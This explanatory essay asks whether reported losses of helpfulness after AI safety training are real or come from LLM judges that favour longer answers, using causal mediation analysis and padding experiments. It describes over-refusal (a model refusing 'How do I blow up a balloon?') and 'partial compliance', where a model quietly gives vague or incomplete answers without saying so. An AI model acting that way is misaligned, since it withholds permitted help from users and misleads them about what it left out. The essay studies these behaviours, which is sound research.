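# Are Reported Tradeoffs Between Safety and Helpfulness Real, or Produced by Judges That Favor Long Answers?

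## Safety training, its reported cost, and how helpfulness is scored

A large language model is a computer program that learns from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into an assistant like ChatGPT by training it further, or fine-tuning it, on examples of good answers and on people's choices between answers. Safety fine-tuning is meant to make the model avoid harmful outputs. Researchers often find that the model then scores lower on tests of helpfulness or ability, and they call this loss an alignment tax or safety tax.

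Many helpfulness scores now come from other language models, prompted to grade an answer or choose the better of two. Some of these LLM judges have a length bias, meaning that they favor longer answers more than the content warrants. A lower score after safety training could therefore mean that the model has become less capable, that it refuses or holds back too much, or only that it writes shorter answers.

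### What safety fine-tuning does to a model

In the simplest method of safety training, trainers collect harmful requests, pair each with the response they want, and adjust the model until such responses become likely. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, analyzed the responses in one widely used dataset of this kind. Most combined a stock refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") with a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, learned from 256 such examples to refuse a question about blowing up a house, but it also refused to answer "How do I blow up a balloon?" Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal.

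Other methods train on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people ranked higher. The assistant is then trained to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

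OpenAI trained its older models either to comply in full or to refuse outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach the company used instead for GPT-5. It allows three kinds of response: a direct answer, a partial answer kept general enough to be safe, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During training, each answer receives a reward r = h × s, where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A thorough but clearly unsafe answer (s = 0) receives no reward. To use invented values, a curt refusal might receive 0.1 and a refusal with useful suggestions 0.6, so training encourages the model to say more when it declines.

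### Where the "tax" came from

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a talk that the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave in August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and used the phrase for the competence lost by insisting on an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants. Alignment can also delay a project. *aligning adds time*, a proposition that Alignment Forum readers can vote on, puts the delay for a careful project at 50% or two years, whichever is less, compared with one that takes every shortcut.

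In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) compared models' test scores with and without a long prompt of fourteen exemplary conversations placed before the input. On two tests of Python programming, the small models did worse with the prompt, but the two largest did noticeably better, which is why the paper has a subsection on alignment "taxes/bonuses". On Lambada, a language test, models of every size scored slightly lower with the prompt.

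InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human feedback, followed a few months later. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that it did worse than GPT-3 on fixed tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing sensible endings to passages (HellaSwag) and translation from French. They recovered much of the loss by mixing the original kind of training text back in. Human raters still preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

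These two early cases differ from most current ones in two ways. No LLM judge produced the losses, and neither team was training a model to refuse. The prompt that Askell and colleagues wrote contained no refusals, and Ouyang and colleagues let their model answer harmful requests. The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* makes the second point about InstructGPT's popularity with raters: the figure leaves out content restrictions, and a model that refuses legitimate uses may pay a further tax. (The essay's three taxes are lost performance, development cost and delay. Only lost performance matters here.)

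Later definitions are more formal and sometimes bolder. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the tax as a subtraction:

Δ = Φ(model before safety training) − Φ(model after safety training)

Φ stands for whatever score the evaluator has chosen. The result depends mostly on that choice, since a Φ that rewards length will give shorter answers lower scores. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, define the safety tax as a general loss of performance that safety training "will inevitably" cause, and cite accuracy losses in reasoning models among their evidence. "Inevitably" is too strong, because in *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), safety fine-tuning changed the scores of four small models by less than four points in either direction on four standard tests. It also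 raised all four models' scores by 9 to 14 points on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods.

The term is also used outside safety. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) applies it to the accuracy a model loses between its raw and finished versions, whatever the purpose of the training in between. The tax ranges from about 1 percentage point for the largest Qwen 3.5 model in the comparison to 9.5 for the largest Gemma 4.

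### Four ways to measure usefulness

**Ground-truth benchmarks** check answers against known correct ones, so a judge's preference for long answers doesn't affect the scores. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, its score on IFEval, which tests whether an answer obeys explicit instructions, fell from 67.3 to 57.1. With DPO, it fell to 41.2. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the score fell from 71.1 to 70.0 with fine-tuning and to 66.2 with DPO. But a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a lower score doesn't prove that the model has forgotten anything. Sun and colleagues list the calibration of refusals among the possible causes.

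**Human ratings** come closest to what users want, but they are slow, expensive and noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. People can also mark an answer down for being short. In a side test on toxic language, one early version of InstructGPT was the least toxic model and also the one that raters liked least. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was producing "very short or degenerate responses", so length may explain why the safer model received a lower rating.

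**Reward models** are built mainly for training, but researchers also use them to score finished answers. They learn from people's choices between answers, so they can reproduce those people's biases. For example, InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions. OpenAI attributed this partly to having told raters to reward humility, which led them to favor hedged answers and the reward model to learn the same preference. A reward model can learn a preference for long answers in the same way.

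LLM judges are cheap enough to grade thousands of open-ended answers. Yuan and colleagues had a reasoning model grade helpfulness from 1 to 4 on about 9,000 prompts, with four answers to each. They averaged only the answers that the grader had also marked safe, so two models' averages can rest on different sets of answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of evaluation research, describes judges that favor answers in a certain position or answers with headings and bullet points. It reports that some newer judges penalize filler while others still favor longer answers. It also warns that refusals often look different from ordinary answers, and that this difference alone can distort a score.

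Length bias can therefore distort the scores of LLM judges and reward models, and possibly human ratings. Ground-truth benchmarks are largely unaffected.

### From single choices to a win rate

Judges often work in pairs. The judge sees a question, the model's answer and a reference answer, and picks one or declares a tie. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the model wins, with ties counting half:

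win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ comparisons

Suppose that before safety training, a model wins 45 of 100 comparisons, ties 10 and loses 45. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate is (45 + 5) ÷ 100 = 50%, which is parity. After safety training, it wins 38, ties 10 and loses 52, for a win rate of 43%. A paper would report a drop of seven percentage points.

Seven answers have gone from winning to losing, and the number 43 gives no hint why. The model might have refused those seven questions. It might have got them wrong. Or it might have answered all seven correctly in half the words, before a judge that likes long answers. (A length-controlled win rate tries to remove this last possibility by estimating what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.)

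Some studies compare a model with its own earlier version, and treat a win rate below 50% as helpfulness lost to safety training. *SHARD* (2026) includes this comparison for a safety-training method called HH-Tune. Only the two retrained Llama models beat their earlier versions on helpfulness. The other models lost or showed no significant difference.

### Four reasons for a lower score

The question "How do I kill the weeds between my paving stones?" is harmless but contains an alarming verb. Before safety training, an imaginary model answers it in 150 words, with a friendly opening, three steps (pour on boiling water, scrape out the roots and fill the joints with sand) and a closing offer of more help. After training, it might give one of the four shorter answers below, each of which could lose to the original.

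| Answer after safety training | Reason for the lower score | What a follow-up would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "Water them well and add fertilizer. Weeds dislike rich soil." | Capability loss | The model gets it wrong however one asks |
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with killing living things." | Over-refusal | The model answers well once the word "kill" is gone |
| "There are several methods, and some carry risks. A garden center can advise you." | Withheld content | The model lists the three steps when the user presses for them |
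| "Pour boiling water on them, scrape out the roots, then fill the joints with sand." | Length bias | All three steps are already there |

A judge is correct to mark down any of the first three, because the user has lost something. In the fourth, only the judge's scoring is wrong. The first is a loss of ability, while the second and third are failures of conduct that different training or a different prompt might repair.

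Kim and Kim's experiment shows that the form of safety training data can greatly change how often a model complies while barely changing its average benchmark score. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same safety examples in two forms, once with the stock refusal and once with the rationale alone. On XSTest-Safe, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the refusal-trained model complied 39% of the time and the rationale-trained model 71%. Their average scores on six ground-truth benchmarks were 54.1 and 53.3. The averages hide some larger differences, including on MMLU, where the refusal-trained model scored almost six points higher, but when the experiment used Mistral-7B, the rationale-trained version scored higher on MMLU. A helpfulness judge would have scored the two Llama models very differently even though their measured ability was about equal.

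Withheld content is harder to detect than refusal because the answer contains no explicit sign of it. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) defines "partial compliance" as a response that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, without mentioning the omission. Kim and Kim instructed their judge to look for a similar behavior, which they call pseudo-compliance, and did not count it as compliance. The 61% of questions that the first version failed to comply with therefore include both outright refusals and over-cautious answers.

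The main difficulty is telling withheld content from length bias, since in both cases a shorter answer loses to a longer one. Whether the missing words mattered is partly a matter of opinion. If the original answer had explained why sand keeps weeds from coming back, one reader would call the explanation useful and another padding.

To interpret a reported drop, a developer needs to know how much each of the four causes contributed. Suppose a win rate falls by seven points. If six of them come from refusals, the developer should fix the refusals. If six come from the judge's preference for long answers, the apparent loss of helpfulness is mostly measurement error, and almost nothing in the model needs fixing.

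Judges' preference for long answers can explain a reported loss of helpfulness only if the answers got shorter, and safety training doesn't always shorten them. OpenAI's o3, which went through refusal training, answered one request about igniting fireworks with a one-sentence apology. GPT-5 declined a nearly identical request at length, with pointers to safety standards and two offers of further help. One-line refusals also aren't the norm. Among the refusals in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 70% gave an ethical reason and 23% were bare. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in safety research toward explanations and safer alternatives, which take more words than a plain no.

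Those examples concern risky requests, while a general helpfulness test consists mostly of harmless ones. The same training could make a model's refusals longer and its answers to harmless requests, such as recipes, shorter, or the reverse. Attributing a drop in helpfulness scores to length therefore requires comparing word counts before and after training on the same prompts that the judge scored.

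## What it means to say that length caused the drop

Suppose a model's answers become shorter after safety training and its win rate falls. Training caused both changes, but that doesn't show that the shorter answers caused the lower win rate.

Statisticians met this problem long before language models existed. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, retell an old example from agriculture. Soil fumigants raise the yield of oats and also reduce the number of eelworms, which attack the crop. Comparing treated and untreated fields shows how much the yield rises, but not how much of the rise comes from having fewer eelworms and how much from the fumigants' other effects.

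Mediation analysis is the branch of statistics that tries to divide an effect in this way. The eelworms are a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. In a judged comparison, safety training is the cause, answer length is a mediator, and the score is the outcome.

### The causal graph

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. Safety training has arrows to refusal, content and length, because it can change whether the model refuses, what its answer contains and how many words it uses. Refusal has arrows to content and length, because a refusal replaces the content and usually changes the length. Content has an arrow to length, because explaining three steps takes more words than explaining one. Refusal, content and length all have arrows to the score.

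Landesberg and Narayan (2025) draw a coarser graph of the same process in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. The model determines the answer, and the judge's score and a trusted label separately measure that answer. Training can affect the score only by changing the answer, because the judge receives nothing else from the model.

In the finer graph, length lies on two routes from training to the score:

- **Training → length → score.** The model says the same things in fewer words, and a judge that likes long answers marks it down.
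- **Training → content → length → score.** The model leaves something out, which makes the answer shorter, and the judge marks it down for being short.

Training can also affect the score through content rather than length (training → content → score). Take the earlier question about killing weeds between paving stones. If the safety-trained model leaves out the advice to fill the joints with sand, a judge may fairly mark its answer down for the omission, then mark it down again for being a few words shorter, which is length bias.

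*Inside the Unfair Judge*, a 2026 study of how bias arises inside judge models, supplies a formal test for the second penalty. According to *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a judge is unbiased if

E[s(𝒯(x))] = E[s(x)]

Here x is the question with its answer, s is the judge's score, E is an average, and 𝒯 is any edit that preserves the answer's facts and logic. One such edit is adding a few empty phrases, and if that raises the average score, the judge has a length bias. This definition is strict because it counts any reward for the extra phrases as bias, even if some users might enjoy them.

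### Four effects

T = 0 denotes the model before safety training, and T = 1 denotes the model after it. L(0) and L(1) are the lengths of the two versions' answers to the same prompt. Y(t, ℓ) is the score that version t's answer would get if its length were ℓ. For example, Y(1, L(0)) is the score the new version's answer would get if it were as long as the old version's.

The rest of this section uses an invented example in which safety training lowers a model's win rate from 50% to 40% and shortens its average answer from 400 tokens to 250. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) An ordinary evaluation measures only two of the four win rates in the table below. The other two are the win rates the answers would get if someone changed their length but kept their content.

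| | At 400 tokens | At 250 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Content before training | 50% (observed) | 47% |
| Content after training | 43% | 40% (observed) |

The **total effect** is the drop that a paper would report:

TE = E[Y(1, L(1))] − E[Y(0, L(0))] = 40 − 50 = −10 points

The **controlled direct effect** compares the two versions with every answer at one chosen length:

CDE(ℓ) = E[Y(1, ℓ)] − E[Y(0, ℓ)]

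In the table it is 43 − 50 = −7 points at 400 tokens, and also −7 points at 250.

The **natural direct effect** lets each answer keep the length it had before training, so a recipe stays long and a yes-or-no answer stays short:

NDE = E[Y(1, L(0))] − E[Y(0, L(0))] = 43 − 50 = −7 points

The **natural indirect effect** changes only the length, from what it was before training to what it is afterwards:

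NIE = E[Y(1, L(1))] − E[Y(1, L(0))] = 40 − 43 = −3 points

The word "natural" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, explains it with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The controlled direct effect is the drug's benefit when every patient takes the same prescribed dose of aspirin. The natural direct effect is its benefit when each patient takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. A manufacturer who wants to know whether the drug would still work without the headaches needs the natural effect. A developer who wants to know the win rate if training no longer shortened answers needs it too. (Older papers use the names "pure direct effect" and "total indirect effect", as *Graphical models for mediation analysis*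 (2018) explains.)

The split is simple here because the judge takes off three points for shortness whatever the content. Suppose instead that the old content would win 49% at 250 tokens, because the judge penalizes a complete answer less for being short. The controlled direct effect is still −7 points at 400 tokens, but at 250 it becomes −9. The indirect effect is −3 points with the new content and −1 with the old. Imai and colleagues define the indirect effect for either condition and show that each must be paired with the opposite direct effect, so that −10 = −3 − 7 = −1 − 9. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of length depends on the content in this way. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total then no longer gives a meaningful causal quantity. Length could correctly be said to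 explain either 30% or 10% of the same model's drop, depending on which content is held fixed.

An unchanged win rate can also hide two effects that cancel. Pearl's example is a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also promotes clots, so the pill may cause some clots directly while preventing others by preventing pregnancies. Safety training that adds long explanations to a model's answers could work the same way. The answers might lose some comparisons because their content is poorer and win others because the judge favors length, so the developer would see no drop in win rate.

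### What each effect requires

The total effect needs the least: the same prompts, judge and reference answers for both versions.

For the controlled direct effect, the developer must also compare answers of equal length. If the only complication is that prompts differ, *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding* gives a simple formula:

CDE(ℓ) = Σₓ {E[Y | T=1, L=ℓ, X=x] − E[Y | T=0, L=ℓ, X=x]} × Pr(X=x)

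X is the kind of prompt, such as a recipe or a coding question. The formula compares answers of equal length within each kind of prompt, then averages across the kinds. It works if length varies as if by chance among answers from the same version of the model to the same kind of prompt.

Natural effects demand more. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* lists four conditions, which in this setting are:

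1. No hidden common cause of training and length.
2. No hidden common cause of training and the score.
3. No hidden common cause of length and the score.
4. No common cause of length and the score, hidden or measured, that training itself has altered.

Assigning the treatment at random guarantees only the first two, according to *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*. Running both versions on identical prompts also guarantees only those two, because the developer controls which version gets which prompt but not how long the model's answer is.

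Imai and colleagues combine these conditions in an assumption called sequential ignorability. It requires the mediator to be as good as random, given the treatment and everything measured before the treatment. Even a randomized experiment can't test this directly, so they recommend a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to overturn the result.

### Why content gets in the way

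Content violates the fourth condition. Training changes it, and it in turn affects both length and the score. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness, because the calculation needs it to give two incompatible accounts of itself. Writing content (C) into the formula shows where. For this purpose a refusal counts as one kind of content. In the notation used here, the term that *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) analyzes becomes

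Y(1, C(1), L(0, C(0)))

This quantity is the score of the new content, C(1), at the length that the old version would have given to the old content, C(0). Calculating it requires both contents for the same prompt. In medicine, nobody observes the equivalent pair, because no patient is both treated and untreated.

The formulas in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) imply that, under standard assumptions, an analyst who has measured content can still estimate the effect along training → length → score, and any effect that passes through neither content nor length, such as one through tone. But the analyst can estimate only the sum of the effects along training → content → score and training → content → length → score, and the argument about judges depends on telling those two apart. In the weeds example, that sum mixes the fair penalty for the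 missing sand with the unfair penalty for the missing words.

Statisticians have proposed several ways around this, each with a price.

One option is to treat content as a single yes-or-no variable. Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele showed in 2014 that the missing information can be recovered for such a variable, provided the treatment moves it in only one direction. Refusal might qualify. If the old version refuses 5% of prompts and the new one 25%, and training never turned a refusal into an answer, then both versions refuse the same 5%, only the new one refuses another 20%, and both answer the remaining 75%. The condition fails if training also led the model to answer some prompts that the old version wrongly refused. Also, a yes-or-no variable can't capture most of what matters in an answer.

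One approach is to assume that training and length don't interact, so that training directly lowers the score by the same number of points at every length. Subtracting this direct effect from the total then leaves the effect due to length. Imai and colleagues trace this approach to the statistician James Robins and quote other researchers who called the assumption "very restrictive and unrealistic".

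An **interventional indirect effect** replaces each answer's length with one drawn at random from the lengths typical of one version or the other. Analysts can estimate it under weaker assumptions than an effect that keeps each answer's own length. But *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) proves that, when the causal graph includes a variable like content, it meets none of the paper's criteria for a measure of mediation. It can differ from zero even when training has no effect through length on the score for any individual prompt, for example if training shortened only the answers to medical questions and the judge rewarded length only in essays.

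**Settle for the controlled direct effect.** This one survives, because it never asks for two contents at once. The formula must now average over each version's own content:

CDE(ℓ) = Σ꜀ E[Y | T=1, L=ℓ, C=c] × Pr(C=c | T=1) − Σ꜀ E[Y | T=0, L=ℓ, C=c] × Pr(C=c | T=0)

The two sums need different weights because using the same mix of content in both would hide any real loss from content that training removed. The calculation also requires recording what each answer contains, which is far more work than counting its tokens.

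Language models are easier to study than patients here, because a developer who has kept the old version can give both versions the same prompt and observe both C(0) and C(1). Each version should answer several times, since its output varies from run to run. These answers still don't show the new content at the old length, so someone has to edit the text to produce it.

### Three points or seven and a half

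Many analysts skip all this and fit a regression. The standard method, which Imai and colleagues credit to the psychologists Baron and Kenny, uses two equations:

L = α₂ + β₂T + error

Y = α₃ + β₃T + γL + error

β₂ is the change in length that comes with training, and γ is the change in score that comes with one more token. Their product, β₂γ, is the estimated effect through length, and β₃ is whatever remains.

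In the invented example, β₂ is −150 tokens. Suppose the regression finds that an answer's win rate is 5 points higher for every 100 extra tokens. Length then "explains" 150 × 5/100 = 7.5 of the 10 lost points, leaving 2.5. A paper might conclude that three-quarters of the drop is not a real loss of helpfulness.

Now suppose somebody pads finished answers with words that add nothing, and their win rate with the judge rises by only 2 points per 100 tokens. By this measure, length bias explains 150 × 2/100 = 3 points, and the other 7 lost points are real.

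The two slopes differ because 100 extra tokens in an ordinary answer usually add content. Suppose they carry, on average, half a piece of useful advice, and a whole piece adds 6 points of win rate. Then an answer with 100 more tokens gains 2 points from the judge's bias and 3 from its content, and the regression slope is the sum, 5 points. The 150 tokens lost in training would have contained three-quarters of a piece of advice, and losing that advice would have lowered the win rate by 4.5 points.

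| Where the ten points went | Points | What the regression blames |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's taste for length | 3 | Length |
| Content that went with the missing words | 4.5 | Length |
| Everything else, such as errors in answers of ordinary length | 2.5 | Training |

Correcting the new win rate with the regression gives 47.5%, and correcting it with the padding test gives 43%. A developer who saw 47.5% would probably release the model, while one who saw 43% would look for the missing advice. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a win rate that also comes from a regression with a term for length, so it matters how much content that term absorbs.

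If the regression included a good measure of content, the slope for length would fall to 2 points per 100 tokens. β₃ would then no longer include the points lost because of missing content, so it would not equal the real loss. To find the real loss, the analyst would have to multiply the new slope by 150 tokens and subtract the result from the total drop.

The 4.5-point figure also depends on the assumption that safety training removes content at the same rate at which ordinary short answers lack it. If training had removed only padding, no advice would have been lost. The regression would still attribute 7.5 points to length, but the 4.5 points would come from some other fault, such as wrong answers.

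Nor is the padding estimate safe, because it multiplies two averages. Imai (2022), in *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, gives a case in which the treatment raises the mediator by 0.2 on average, the mediator raises the outcome by 0.2 on average, and yet the effect through the mediator is −0.2. Ten prompts are enough to reproduce the trick:

- On two prompts, training shortens the answer, and the judge happens to prefer the short one.
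- On four, the judge prefers a long answer, but training leaves the length alone.
- On the other four, training leaves the length alone and the judge doesn't care about it.

Shortening the answers wins the model two extra comparisons, but multiplying the averages predicts a loss, because on average training shortens answers and the judge rewards length. Running the padding test on the same prompts whose answers training shortened, and looking at each kind of prompt separately, avoids this error.

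### Why refusals can't simply be left out

Refusals are short and usually lose, so an analyst might compare only the prompts that the model answered. Suppose the ten-point drop in the invented example was measured on 100 prompts, and that the new version refuses 20 of them and the old version none.

| | 80 prompts the new version answers | 20 prompts it refuses | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins before training | 44 | 6 | 50 |
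| Wins after training | 40 | 0 | 40 |

On the 80 prompts that the new version still answers, it wins 40 comparisons, or 50%, while the old version won 44, or 55%. The new version has therefore become worse at the questions it still answers. Dropping the refusals hides this when the new version's 50% is compared with the old version's average over all 100 prompts. That average was also 50%, which makes the tax seem to have disappeared, but it was below 55% only because the old version did badly on the other 20 prompts.

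This is selection bias, because the new version refuses prompts of a certain kind, and the kind of prompt also affects the chance of winning. Yuan and colleagues averaged over safe answers alone, which risks the same bias.

Comparing both versions on the 80 prompts that both answer is fair, but the result applies only to those prompts. Statisticians call such a group a principal stratum, meaning a set of cases defined by what would happen to them with and without the treatment. Imai and colleagues call this group "latent" because in medicine nobody can tell who belongs to it. A developer with two versions of a model can check which prompts both answer. Any report of the four wins lost on these prompts also has to include the six lost to refusals.

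Refusals also distort estimates of how much length lowered the score. Suppose the new version refuses 20% of prompts. The old version's answers average 400 tokens both on those prompts and on the rest, while the new version's refusals average 30 tokens and its other answers average 305. The new version's overall average is then 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 305 = 250 tokens, as before. But refusals account for 74 of the 150 tokens lost per prompt. A judge that rejects a 30-token refusal is unlikely to accept it with 370 tokens of padding. If padding a refusal gains nothing, length bias can only have lowered the score through the other 76 tokens. At 2 points per 100 tokens, that is about 1.5 points instead of 3.

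### The ideal experiment

No amount of scoring unedited answers would fill the two empty cells in the first table. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) explains that researchers who control only the treatment can't calculate natural effects, but can calculate upper and lower limits for them. The limits for the direct effect sometimes exclude zero. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) shows that the limits for the indirect effect always include zero when the mediator and the outcome each have two values, such as short or long and win or loss, so such an experiment can't show even whether shortening the answers helped or hurt.

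More judges wouldn't solve the problem either. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) models a panel's scores as x = uq + vc, where q is quality, c is a superficial feature such as verbosity, and u and v describe how the judges respond to each. The paper proves that even unlimited scores aren't enough to identify which direction, u or v, corresponds to quality, because rotating the two together leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. Pairs of answers that differ only in the superficial feature supply the missing information.

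In the ideal experiment, therefore, an editor takes the old and new versions' answers to each prompt and produces four texts: the old content at the old length, the old content at the new length, the new content at the old length, and the new content at the new length. The judge compares all four with the same reference answer, in random order. Comparing texts with the same content shows how much the judge rewards length, and comparing texts of the same length shows what training did to the content. The four texts together also show whether the penalty for shortness depends on the content.

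This resembles what Imai and colleagues call a crossover design. Each subject goes through both conditions, and in the second round the experimenter holds the mediator at the value it took in the first. The first round can influence the second when the subjects are people, but not when the subject is a judge model that starts each comparison afresh.

Their other main requirement, consistency, is harder to meet. An edited answer must get the score that an unedited answer with the same content and length would get. Repetitive padding fails this test if the judge penalizes repetition, because the experiment then measures the effect of repetition as well as length. Having a language model rewrite the answers can avoid clumsy padding, but the model may also make changes that weren't requested. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing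 errors, whatever change they had asked for. If the original contains errors and the rewrite doesn't, the judge may prefer the rewrite because of the corrections rather than the requested change.

Their solution is to rewrite twice. To test the reward for length on a long answer y, one would ask for a short version, then ask for a long version of the short one, and compare those two:

δ = R(Re(Re(y, short), long)) − R(Re(y, short))

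Re is the rewriting model, and R is the score. Both texts have now been through the rewriter, so they no longer differ in typing errors that it corrects. Reber and colleagues prove that the average of such differences is right if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the change, and if their influence on the score adds to that of the feature under test. The first condition is doubtful for length. A rewriter that shortens an answer may drop a detail, and when it lengthens the result it can't recover that detail and may invent another. Someone who doesn't know which text is which should therefore list the useful points in each and discard pairs whose lists differ.

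The direction of the change also matters, because adding a feature to answers that lack it can have a quite different effect from removing it from answers that have it. Reber and colleagues estimate these two effects separately. In the invented example, safety training shortened long answers, so an experiment that only pads short ones could misestimate the effect of losing 150 tokens.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) ran a small test of this kind on a different question, why two Gemma models acting as judges gave different scores to the same texts. Among the features it could observe, length and style were most strongly correlated with the gap. It then made two separate edits to each of the 24 texts with the most extreme gaps. One edit compressed the text, typically to 69% of its length, while keeping every technical claim and number. The other removed hedging and emphasis but left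 the length almost unchanged. Neither had a detectable effect. Compression changed the size of the gap by 0.02 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range from −0.15 to 0.21, and the style edit changed it by 0.04. So length was correlated with the judges' disagreement but did not cause it, at least not by an amount that 24 texts could reveal. Both judges could still share the same bias toward long answers, because the test measured only the difference between them.

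To apply the method to safety training, an experimenter would also need to vary content at a fixed length, for instance by replacing one of the three steps for killing weeds with an equally long sentence that adds no information. This isn't feasible when one version refuses, because a 400-token recipe can't fit into the 30 tokens of a refusal, and neither version writes anything like a 400-token refusal. The editing experiment should therefore use only prompts that both versions answer, and the wins lost to refusals should be counted separately.

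## Experiments on how much judges reward length

Since 2024, researchers have run simpler versions of the editing experiment, lengthening or shortening finished answers and checking whether the judge's verdict changes. Most of these answers have nothing to do with safety training, so the results show how judges respond to length but don't measure the tradeoff between safety and helpfulness.

Saito, Wachi and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 favored longer answers more than people did. This kind of comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

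### Shorter answers and wrong answers

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered the answers of a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B in four ways and had GPT-4o-mini judge each version. The answers were to the 500 questions in Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark on which a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini also did most of the rewriting, under instructions not to change or remove any factual claim. For the version with factual errors, the researchers changed one important fact per answer themselves, for example by replacing "always" with "never".

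| Change to every answer | Share of the original score lost |
|---|---|
| More repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

On this scale, a model with a win rate of 50% would fall to 43.5% if every answer contained a serious error, and to 18.5% if every answer were as short as possible.

The 63% measures more than length bias. Compressing an answer as far as possible removes explanations, examples and layout that a user might miss, even if every factual claim survives. In the causal graph, this edit changes content as well as length. The 13% is also hard to interpret, because a small judge may have failed to notice one wrong fact in a long answer. The two figures therefore don't measure how much judges value length relative to accuracy. They do show that a model can lose most of its score with a 2024 judge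 while keeping its claims, and a loss of that size would be much larger than the seven-point drop in the earlier example.

Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to rate each answer overall and on five criteria. With a panel of four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), they calculated the correlation between models' ratings on each criterion and their overall scores. The average correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

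The very high correlation between style ratings and overall scores doesn't prove that style drives the verdict, because a judge that forms one general impression and records it twice would produce the same correlation. The result for conciseness is more informative. The prompt asked judges to consider conciseness, and they rated it separately, but those ratings had almost no relation to the overall score. Either the judges gave conciseness no weight, or the models that wrote concisely were worse in other ways that canceled the benefit.

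If judges reward presentation, their rankings should differ from those of ground-truth benchmarks. Feuer and colleagues compared how four leaderboards ranked eight leading models. The rankings from the two ground-truth benchmarks, LiveBench and HELM, correlated at 0.94. Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses an LLM judge, correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. However, the sample is small, and a test of conversation could rank models differently from a test of facts even if judges didn't reward presentation. The agreement with human votes also means that judges may share some preferences with people.

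For a larger comparison, Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench (short for "Substance Outweighs Style"), which has 152,380 test items. It covers world knowledge, instruction following and safety, and every question has a known answer. Judges' preferences did not correlate with scores in any of these three areas. A lower win rate after safety training is therefore weak evidence that the model knows less or follows instructions less well.

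### Padding that should change nothing

Compression can remove something useful, but padding need not add anything. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so that an unbiased judge should declare a tie. The bias score is

b = P(judge prefers the longer answer) − P(judge prefers the shorter answer)

Since a tie counts half a win, the longer answer's win rate is ½ + b/2.

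Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, which means that the padded answers won 72% against their own shorter versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned the other way at −0.12. (A summary line in the same paper describes all five judges as preferring concise answers, which these figures contradict.)

With 50 pairs, a score of −0.12 means the judge preferred the short answer six more times than the long one. Chance could easily produce that margin unless the judge called most of the other pairs ties. The score of +0.44 means the judge preferred the long answer 22 more times than the short one, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

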